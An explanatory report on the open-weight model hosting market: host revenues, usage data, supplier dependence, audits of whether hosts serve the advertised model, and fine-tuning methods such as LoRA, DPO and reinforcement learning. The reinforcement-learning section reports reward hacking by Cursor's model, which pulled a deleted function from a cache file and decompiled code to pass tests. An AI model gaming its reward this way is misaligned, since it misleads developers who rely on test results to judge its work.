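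Together AI's annualised revenue was $1.2 billion in the second quarter, according to The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*, a reprint from The New York Times. Its valuation is about seven times that. Baseten's $13 billion valuation in June was about 22 times Sacra's estimate of its annualised revenue in March, so investors evidently expected faster growth or better margins from Baseten. The company said in December that its recurring revenue had tripled since June. If Sacra's estimate was right and revenue didn't fall between March and June, the new figure is at least $1.8 billion a year.

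### How much people use open-weight models

Nobody counts all the tokens that open-weight models produce, because people who self-host don't have to report their use. The most detailed public data come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway passes requests from customers' applications to open and closed models. Gillin cites Vercel figures showing that open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. The share peaked at 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

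Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that they handled 29% of tokens in June for under 4% of spending. In July the shares were 36% and 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The average open-weight token in July therefore cost about a sixth as much as the average token from other models. Anthropic received 65% of July's spending and handled 30% of the tokens.

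A few models have a large effect on the token share. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July, or about half of the open-weight total. Work by agents also raises the token count. Requests to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to Moonshot's earlier K2.5, so token use can grow without a matching rise in the number of tasks.

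The rise in spending is better evidence that open-weight models are increasingly being used for valuable work. Nearly all of the increase went to K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so the customers who chose them were not simply looking for the lowest price.

Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI as open-weight developers. That leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and every American open-weight model, so the true open-weight share on the gateway is higher. The spending figures use each developer's list price, regardless of what the customer paid.

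On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 34% in January to 65% in June, according to a Citi analysis cited by The Star. On Vercel, their June share was less than half that. Vercel's narrower count may explain part of the gap, but the two routers differ too much in the same month for either to represent the whole market. People use routers partly to switch between models. Neither set of figures includes a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a hospital that runs Qwen on its own server. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, concludes that open models are still only a fraction of overall inference.

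Constellation Research also reports that about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway ran at least one open-weight model in production in June. A company that used one in a single small application would be counted. Open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens that month, so much of the use presumably came from smaller companies or a few very heavy users.

The hosts' own growth figures are harder to interpret. According to The Star, the number of tokens Together AI processes per month grew 10,000-fold in a year. The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* reports the company's statement, based on OpenRouter data, that use of open-source models on its platform tripled over the same period. The two figures can't measure the same thing, and the larger one is hard to reconcile with revenue. If Together AI now sells about $400 million of tokens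 a year, a 10,000-fold rise at constant prices would imply annual sales of only $40,000 twelve months earlier. Token prices have fallen, but not nearly enough to explain the discrepancy.

Counts of public projects show interest rather than use. GitHub, a site for sharing code, had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites this figure but warns that a public project isn't necessarily open in any meaningful way.

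### Dependence on Nvidia

Together AI's platform runs on Nvidia processors, and Sacra describes a plan to install up to 100,000 more of them across Europe by 2028. Hosts can also use chips designed by AMD, Google or Amazon, and Cerebras built its business on chips it designed itself. But much of the work that makes a host fast is specific to the hardware. A 4-bit format or attention program tuned for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted and retested before it works as well on another company's chips.

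Nvidia has also invested in Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten. Some of that money comes back to Nvidia when the hosts buy or rent its processors, so Nvidia has partly paid for the sector's growth. It is unclear how much of the growth this explains, because the companies don't disclose how much Nvidia contributed to each funding round. Nvidia was one of at least thirteen investors in Together AI's round and did not lead it. It probably has more influence over these companies as a chip supplier than as a shareholder.

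Nvidia will soon have influence over Hugging Face, the site from which most people download weights. Its chief executive announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*), which implies around $150 million a year. Relative to revenue, Nvidia is paying far more than investors paid for any of the hosts. It presumably values Hugging Face's position, since more than 200,000 companies use the site to find, test and deploy models.

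Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and that customers won't need Nvidia processors to build on it or deploy through it. The announcement doesn't include a time period for these promises or a way to enforce them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the promise about models, because it sells chips to whoever runs them and so gains from a wide choice of popular models. It has less reason to help customers move to a competitor's chips, and small defaults, such as which format a download page offers first, could affect whether they do.

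### Dependence on Chinese developers

The strongest models that American hosts sell are Chinese. All four developers in Vercel's open-weight figures are Chinese, as is the maker of the best open-weight model at the end of 2026. Bresnick argues that this works against the US government's aim of leading in both chips and models, because American data centres help Chinese models spread and bring in revenue for their developers.

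The risk to hosts comes mainly from future models. Nobody can recall the copies of K3 or DeepSeek that they already have, but a Chinese developer could stop publishing its best weights or license them on stricter terms. Moonshot's licence for K3 already requires hosts with revenue above $20 million to get Moonshot's consent before selling the model. Together AI and Baseten are both far above that threshold, so they need consent.

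Governments could also interrupt the supply of models. American proposals to restrict Chinese models would affect hosts directly. The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips located in other countries, could affect hosts indirectly by slowing the development of the next models.

Hosts do have alternatives. Several Chinese developers compete, and Tunguz describes how the lead in open-model use passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and later to others, so no one company controls the supply. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing models at once, hosts could fall back on American ones. On 3 December the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Switching would be a real loss for a host whose customers want the strongest model available, but a smaller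 one for a host that mostly serves small or specialised models. Some hosts also make their own models. In October, Baseten released joey-1, a model for making decisions, priced at a cent per million tokens.

### Is hosting a commodity?

Tokens from an open-weight model are close to a commodity, a product that buyers consider the same whoever sells it, so that sellers compete mainly on price. Every host can download the same weights and free engines. When K3's weights came out, most hosts selling it on OpenRouter charged the same price. Vercel notes that changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, and changing hosts can be just as simple.

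Large customers already divide their business between hosts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Decagon, which makes customer-service software, both appear in Sacra's list of Together AI's customers and in Baseten's *Announcing our Series F*. The announcement also says that Baseten's revenue grew 20-fold in a year while its inference volume grew 40-fold. Its revenue per unit of inference therefore roughly halved. Sacra lists falling prices as a risk to Together AI, which still rents much of its hardware, though lower prices can be sustainable if costs fall as quickly. The general cloud providers are another threat because they can add open-weight models to their existing contracts with large companies.

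The evidence on margins gives the argument only limited support. Sacra estimates Together AI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about 45%. That is low for a software company but good for a seller of commodities. In the same profile, Sacra says Together AI roughly breaks even on inference. If that means zero gross margin on inference, machine rental would need a margin of nearly 70% to bring the average to 45%. That is hard to believe, because Together AI itself rents many of those machines. The breakeven claim may be out of date, or it may include research and sales costs.

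The hosts reply that their customers increasingly run models nobody else has. Fireworks uses the term "specialized intelligence" for an open model tuned on a company's own data. Baseten places its engineers with customers to train such models, then serves them. Custom models have no comparable public price on OpenRouter. To change hosts, the owner would also have to move test sets, training software and perhaps a drafting model fitted to the model's traffic.

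TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* reports net dollar retention above 400%, which is Baseten's best evidence that its customers are loyal. At that rate, customers who together paid $1 million in an earlier period, typically a year before, now pay more than $4 million, even after subtracting any who left. This shows that customers' spending is growing quickly and that few large customers have left. It doesn't show that they couldn't leave, because a company can quadruple its spending at Baseten while spending just as much at Together AI. The figure also doesn't separate spending on custom models from spending on standard ones.

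Custom models give customers less reason to stay with one host if they can download the tuned weights and ask other hosts for bids. The hosts' reply is strongest for companies that retrain often and want one supplier to handle the whole cycle. The commodity argument is more convincing for standard models sold by the token, where the advantage should go to whoever can fill large clusters most cheaply. But that argument assumes that two hosts selling the same model deliver the same output, and buyers comparing prices can't assume this because each host chooses its own number formats, cache settings and drafting rules.

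## Whether two hosts serve the same model

Two hosts that both list DeepSeek V4 Flash may not run the same weights, and even if they do, their services may not behave the same. Two services behave the same if a given prompt is equally likely to produce a given answer at both. This depends partly on each host's software, which controls what text reaches the model, how each token is picked and when the answer is cut off. A host can also alter the weights, for example by quantising them, with so little effect that tests don't detect it.

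Scores for the same model can differ widely between hosts. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists scores that OpenRouter measured for hosts of one date-stamped version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own service got 90% on a set of hard science questions and 81% on a test of using software tools to help airline customers. DigitalOcean, nominally running the same weights, got 75% and 58%. Most hosts came within a few points of DeepSeek on the science questions but scored five to seven points lower than it on the airline test.

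### How the same weights give different answers

Before a model processes a conversation, the host's software arranges the text into a single sequence of tokens, using a template that marks who wrote what. A host that uses the wrong template, or adds its own instructions, gives the model a different input. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a scan of 75 open-weight endpoints (each one host's service for one model) on OpenRouter, in which 44% departed from the official template.

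A host can introduce errors into a model's tool calls. The model writes a request to use a tool as marked-up text, and the host's parser converts it into structured data for the customer's program. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that two of the five hosts of Meta's Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs and similar text as numbers. Those two scored about 50% on tool calling, against 59% for a correct installation. Input can also fail to reach the model. When Moustafa sent small test images to MiniMax M3, the model replied at two hosts that it had received no image.

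A host's settings also affect a model's answers. Temperature controls how strongly the engine favours likely tokens, and hosts choose different defaults. Many models also have an effort setting for how much they reason before answering. In Moustafa's test, four hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared to ignore it. Some hosts limit the length of an answer, so a reasoning model may be cut off before it reaches a conclusion.

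Two careful hosts serving the same model won't produce identical text. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests are in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference can change which one is chosen, and the answers diverge from there. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two small models, always taking the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly. A difference in wording is therefore not evidence that a host is serving a different or worse model.

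### How much accuracy hosts lose

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran the official weights of six models on its own machines and compared 103 endpoints with them in October and November 2026. It ran 500 tool-calling tasks 3 times each, 250 hard academic questions 10 times each, and 25 questions about long documents 25 times each. The index is the average of an endpoint's three scores, each as a percentage of the score the same model got on the company's machines.

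| Model | Endpoints | Significantly below the reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

If all 103 endpoints served the model correctly, about three would still fall below the reference by chance at 95% confidence, so chance alone can't explain 24 failures. But over three-quarters of the endpoints were statistically consistent with the reference, so a buyer who avoids the known bad ones can usually get close to the model's full accuracy.

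The largest losses came from limits on answer length. One host of GLM-5.3 stopped answers at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the academic questions, against 63.6% for the reference. The index averages three tests, so such a host could still score about 70 overall if it did well on the other two. The separate scores are therefore more useful to buyers with difficult problems. Two hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash did not cut answers off, but their models produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens and scored 48% instead of 55%.

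Quantisation, which customers often suspect first, did little measurable harm. All three 4-bit endpoints of GLM-5.3 Flash were in line with the 8-bit reference, and a 4-bit endpoint of Muse Spark Open was in line with its 16-bit reference. Moustafa likewise found that the 4-bit hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored in the middle of the 8-bit hosts' range on the science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the official weights of Kimi K3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already store the experts in 4 bits, so a host that declares 4-bit weights for these models isn't necessarily reducing their precision.

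These results don't rule out a small loss of quality from quantisation, because the index's margin of error averages about four points. The loss may also be larger for small models. In tests by Cai and colleagues, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored within half a point of the original on general knowledge and on mathematics, while Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on the same mathematics test.

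### Comparing samples from a host with the reference weights

An accuracy test can miss changes that don't affect the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. The auditor gives the same prompts to the host and to the reference weights, typically 25 prompts with ten answers each, then counts how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. The auditor can estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce by shuffling the source labels many times and recomputing the gap each time.

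In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama endpoints in summer 2024, for under a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the audited hosts, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no host learned of the results before publication.

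A simplified, invented example shows how false alarms arise. Suppose an auditor labels an answer "odd" if the reference model would rarely write it. 1% of the reference model's answers are odd, compared with 40% of answers from a cheaper model that the host might use instead. The auditor sends 200 prompts and raises an alarm if at least six answers are odd. The chance of an alarm for each model follows from the binomial distribution.

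| What the host does | Share of odd answers | Chance of an alarm at 6 or more | Chance of an alarm at 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the right model with standard settings | 1% | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Runs the right model with its own added prompt | 3% | 56% | 4% |
| Sends 5% of requests to the cheaper model | 2.95% | 54% | 4% |
| Sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model | 4.9% | 93% | 39% |

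The false-alarm rate is 1.6% only if the host uses the auditor's settings. If an honest host adds a prompt that triples the share of odd answers, it fails the test more than half the time, and the auditor can't use the count to distinguish it from a host that diverts 5% of requests. Raising the threshold to 11 protects the honest host, but the test then misses most cases of 10% diversion.

Real tests have the same problem. Parikh cites a finding that equality testing wrongly rejected 67% of honest models when the host had added a prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve this by measuring how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer, correcting for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counting the answers that still stand out. The threshold allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was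 at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints. When 10% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never did in another setting, where the substitute was the previous Qwen model as served by its own developer. The paper judged hosts honest from their documentation and their response to a temperature setting, so it can't rule out that one of them was cheating.

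Sensitive tests find differences between almost any two hosts of the same model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers and strings and could tell 14 of 15 such pairs of hosts apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level code. For most buyers, it is therefore more useful to know whether a host is running another model altogether, and whether its version does the job worse, than whether two hosts are strictly identical.

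### How often hosts substitute another model

Parikh's test identifies the model from its one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a sound". Models' answers follow stable patterns, and 40 answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. In October 2026 Parikh audited 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter for $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised, although 18 of those 92 differed detectably from other hosts of the same model.

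Only one of the four mismatches clearly came from a different model. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4 and identified itself as Gemma. On three test messages, it also charged for exactly the number of input tokens Gemma 4 would use. The host replied that it served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint was gone from OpenRouter by 20 October. A second mismatch was probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off. Parikh could not explain the other two, one of which came from the developer Mistral's own service.

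One confirmed case in 96 suggests that hosts on OpenRouter rarely replace a model entirely. The audit is less able to detect hosts that send a small share of requests to a different model, and a host could evade it by recognising the published questions and sending them to the right model. Unofficial resellers have a much worse record. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues report that about 46% of the endpoints in that study failed identity checks.

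### Developers' checks on hosts

Moonshot AI began checking other companies' versions of Kimi after users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these scores to wrong sampling settings, but the company also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. It now publishes a set of tests for hosts and customers. One checks image input in five minutes, and another uses long mathematical answers to expose cache faults and quantisation damage. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before launch.

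The tool-calling test checks whether a model calls a tool when it should and whether the call has the required format. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 calls from Moonshot's own service and 1,703 from Fireworks, all correctly formatted. Fireworks' version made 13% fewer calls, which a check of the format alone would not have shown.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. Artificial Analysis offers a more independent comparison and publishes its server settings, so a host that disputes a result can repeat the test.

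### What a customer can verify

A customer can find many faults without the host's cooperation by running a sample of its own tasks, including its longest prompts and tool calls. It should also check that the effort setting changes the number of reasoning tokens, and compare how many input tokens several hosts bill for the same message. An unusually high count suggests an added prompt or a different template. A customer using a router has to restrict its requests to one host first, because in Parikh's test four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to the endpoint serving Gemma. The customer needs to repeat these checks, since a host can change its software at any time.

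Some hosts also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues regard these as the strongest evidence available from software, because even quantisation changes them. The customer needs to compare them with those from a reference copy of the model, and must allow for small differences between chips.

Customers cannot detect some kinds of cheating by testing a host's outputs. A host could handle suspected test questions differently from ordinary requests, or divert too few requests to another model for the customer to notice. It could also bill for tokens the model never produced, which *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes leaves no trace in the output. In these cases, the customer has to trust the host or demand proof of what it ran.

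Hardware attestation can provide proof that a host is running the published model. The host runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which signs a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of the published files. When Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-weight model and 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by under 3% and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and the fingerprint of the serving software is of little use unless the software is open to inspection. Attestation also can't show that the software works properly.

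Self-hosting lets the user choose the files and settings directly, but it doesn't guarantee the right result. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 from the published weights. Tool calling was "broken" at first, although Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls on the same benchmark without a formatting error.

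## How open-weight models are fine-tuned

Fine-tuning trains a released model further on new data or rewards, which changes its weights. Hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten hope the resulting custom models will keep their customers loyal. A company can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by prompting or retrieval.

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A company can put its rules, house style and a few sample answers at the top of every request, and can edit them in a minute. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and pastes them into the prompt. Both methods add tokens to every request.

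Retrieval works well for facts, especially ones that change. When an insurer's prices change, it can replace one document, and the model can cite the new one. If the insurer had trained the prices into the weights, it would have to train again, and the model might still mix old prices with new ones. Fine-tuning is better for behaviour that is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as using an unusual tool or judging documents as an experienced analyst would. Many products combine retrieval, fine-tuning and prompting. Prompting is the easiest to try and to undo, so it usually makes sense to start there.

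### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, using the same steps as the original training. A program runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, to choose the step size.

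Fine-tuning every weight takes much more memory than inference. In a common set-up, each weight needs 2 bytes for a 16-bit working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two running averages. That makes 16 bytes, compared with 2 for running the model at 16 bits. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 16 GB to run and 128 GB to train, plus space for intermediate results. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion weights, would need about 16.6 terabytes to train, the memory of nearly 120 Nvidia H200 processors. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, estimates that this kind of training usually takes about ten times as many processors as inference.

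### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where the model used a matrix of weights W, it now uses

W + BA

where A and B are two much smaller matrices. In practice a constant also scales BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it turns a list of 8,192 numbers into another list of the same length. At rank 16, A condenses the 8,192 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into 8,192 corrections, which the model adds to W's output. A and B have 131,072 numbers each, so training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of W's 67,108,864, or 0.4% as many. The product BA is as large as W, but all its corrections are computed from those 16 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

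At 16 bytes per trained number, full fine-tuning of this matrix takes about 1.07 GB of memory. LoRA takes 138 MB, nearly all of it for the fixed 16-bit weights. In this example, LoRA also needs only 67% as many multiplications. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of W. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6NR, where R is the rank.

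Because W doesn't change, it can also be quantised. QLoRA stores the base model in memory at 4 bits per weight. The gradient passes through these fixed weights to A and B, which stay at higher precision. An 8-billion-weight base takes a little over 4 GB this way, so a good gaming computer can fine-tune it. Full fine-tuning can't work directly on 4-bit weights, because each weight has only sixteen possible values and most updates are too small to move it from one to the next.

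The drawback is that the matrices A and B, together usually called the adapter, partly learn to correct the rounding errors of the 4-bit base, so they may work slightly less well with the 16-bit original. Permanently adding BA to the 4-bit weights requires rounding them again, which can erase some of what the adapter learned.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It tried many learning rates, which set the size of each update, so that a poorly chosen rate would not determine the result. With small and medium-sized sets of worked examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. When there was more data than the adapter could absorb, LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning, and low-rank adapters fell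 behind first.

A rough calculation shows where that limit might be. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and ordinary text contains about 1 bit per token that the model can't already predict. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model had 700 million weights, so a rank-16 version would have about 44 million and could memorise about 88 million tokens. That is far more than most companies' fine-tuning datasets contain, but far less than the trillions of tokens in pretraining. The estimate is crude because a useful fine-tune doesn't need to memorise its data, and an adapter can become less efficient before it is full.

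Many people apply LoRA only to the attention layers, as the method's inventors recommended in 2021. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, this did worse than applying it to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, even when the two adapters were about the same size. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each update used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help.

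The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. A team that reuses its settings from full fine-tuning could therefore get a poor result and wrongly blame LoRA.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information a reward carries. Its run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt provides one bit (right or wrong), the model had 320,000 bits to learn, while the adapter had 3 million parameters.

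Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same match on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model with little data, and the same tenfold difference in learning rates. Neither set of experiments covers long agent tasks on a model the size of Kimi.

### One base model, many adapters

A host can keep one copy of a base model in memory and use it to serve many customers' adapters. At each layer, the engine multiplies the whole batch by W, then adds each customer's BA correction. vLLM and SGLang support this. The rank-16 adapter described above takes about 88 MB at 16 bits, so a hundred of them need under 9 GB on top of the 16 GB base model, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 1.6 TB.

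This affects how customers pay. A host can charge by the token for an adapter's output from a shared service, while a fully fine-tuned model generally needs a dedicated deployment. Permanently adding BA to W removes LoRA's small extra computation, but the merged model then generally needs a dedicated deployment too.

Customers can share a base only if they have all fine-tuned exactly the same model, so a host will probably offer sharing only for popular models. The adapters also change the keys and values that the model computes, so two customers can't reuse each other's cache even if their prompts begin identically.

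Baseten has experimented with continuously merging rank-1 adapters into a model on the same processors that serve it. The aim is for the model to learn from feedback while people use it, instead of its owner retraining it every few weeks.

### Learning from worked examples

The simplest training signal is a set of prompts with good answers. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

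where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the good answer, and p is the probability the model gives that token after seeing the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one at 0.1 adds 2.3, so the largest corrections come from tokens the model didn't expect.

During this training the model always continues someone else's good answer, but in use it has to continue its own, so after an early mistake it may be in a situation that no example covered. It also copies any errors in the examples. Training on a narrow set of examples can damage abilities and habits that those examples don't exercise, including the habit of refusing dangerous requests.

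One remedy is to let the model write its own answers during training, guided by the examples. MIT researchers developed this method, called self-distillation fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports a test of it on tool use. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 42.9% before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% after self-distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning thus achieved most of the gain that self-distillation did, at least on this task.

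### Learning from preferences

For many tasks, people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a perfect one. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to use such judgements, lowers the loss

L = −log σ(β × [(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one; p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under a fixed copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given change in p. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against its starting value.

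The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the log probability of the preferred answer drops by 2, and that of the rejected answer drops by 7. The gap is 5, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. But the preferred answer is about a seventh as likely as before, and the lost probability may have gone to answers that nobody rated.

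The model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct judgements. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, it may learn to write at length.

### Learning from checkable outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to write example answers, but they need a reliable way to check the model's. This is easiest for tasks such as mathematics, programming and database queries, where software can check the result, for example by running the query. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to database queries because the frontier models that score in the mid-80s on a standard test cost too much for high-volume use.

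The objective that Thinking Machines Lab used, which training tries to raise, is

Σ (p_learner / p_sampler) × advantage

added up over the tokens of an attempt. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. If one of four attempts passes, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. The fraction compares a token's probability in the model being trained with its probability in the copy that wrote the attempt, which may be running slightly older weights.

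GRPO, a popular version of this method, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. This can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all four attempts pass but one loses 0.01 for being too long. After the division, that attempt's advantage is −1.73, the same magnitude as for a single pass among three failures. The coding company Cursor left out the division for this reason when training a model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

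The best-known failure is reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples from its next model. Cursor removed a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it, and used the program's tests as the reward. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and extracted a deleted function's signature from it. In the other it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring software. A small company that checks only whether the score is rising could easily miss this behavior.

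It is also hard to tell which step was wrong from a reward for a whole attempt. A coding attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. It then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

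### Tinker and managed services

Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers write their own training loop without running the machines. The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and calls four functions: "sample" generates text, "forward_backward" computes gradients, "optim_step" updates the weights and "save_state" stores a copy. For reinforcement learning, the program would sample several attempts at a problem, score them with its own code, send back the attempts with their advantages to compute gradients, then update the weights and repeat. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, customers can switch to another base model by changing one string in the program.

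A training run on Tinker normally creates a LoRA adapter. By October 2026, Tinker's models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion weights and included Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. The customer controls the loss, the rewards and the tests, but the training data pass through Thinking Machines Lab's systems. The company promises never to train on them. It can also offer a model for fine-tuning before it publishes the weights, as it did with Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

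TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Tinker's prices for that model as $1.50 per million tokens for training and $1 per million for sampling, with texts of up to 64,000 tokens. One pass over 10,000 worked examples of 2,000 tokens would cost $30. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts of 4,000 tokens at each problem, would cost about $3,200 before the charge for reading the prompts. A company would probably spend more than either amount on preparing good examples or writing reliable checks.

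A managed service runs the training loop as well. The customer typically uploads a file of examples, chooses a base model and a few settings, and gets back a tuned model ready to serve. This takes less skill than using Tinker, but a customer who needs an unusual loss or reward depends on the options the provider has built.

The three large independent hosts offer different services beyond the standard fine-tuning options. Together AI rents out clusters, so a customer that outgrows those options can run its own training software there. Fireworks can run the part of reinforcement learning that generates attempts while the customer does the training elsewhere, as it did for Cursor. Baseten places its engineers with customers, which suits a company that has valuable data but no machine-learning team.

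### Cursor's coding models

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, with much more training than most fine-tuning involves. It first continued pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in its coding tool. Cursor updated all the weights in both stages. Doing so in the first stage fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets.

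Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had.

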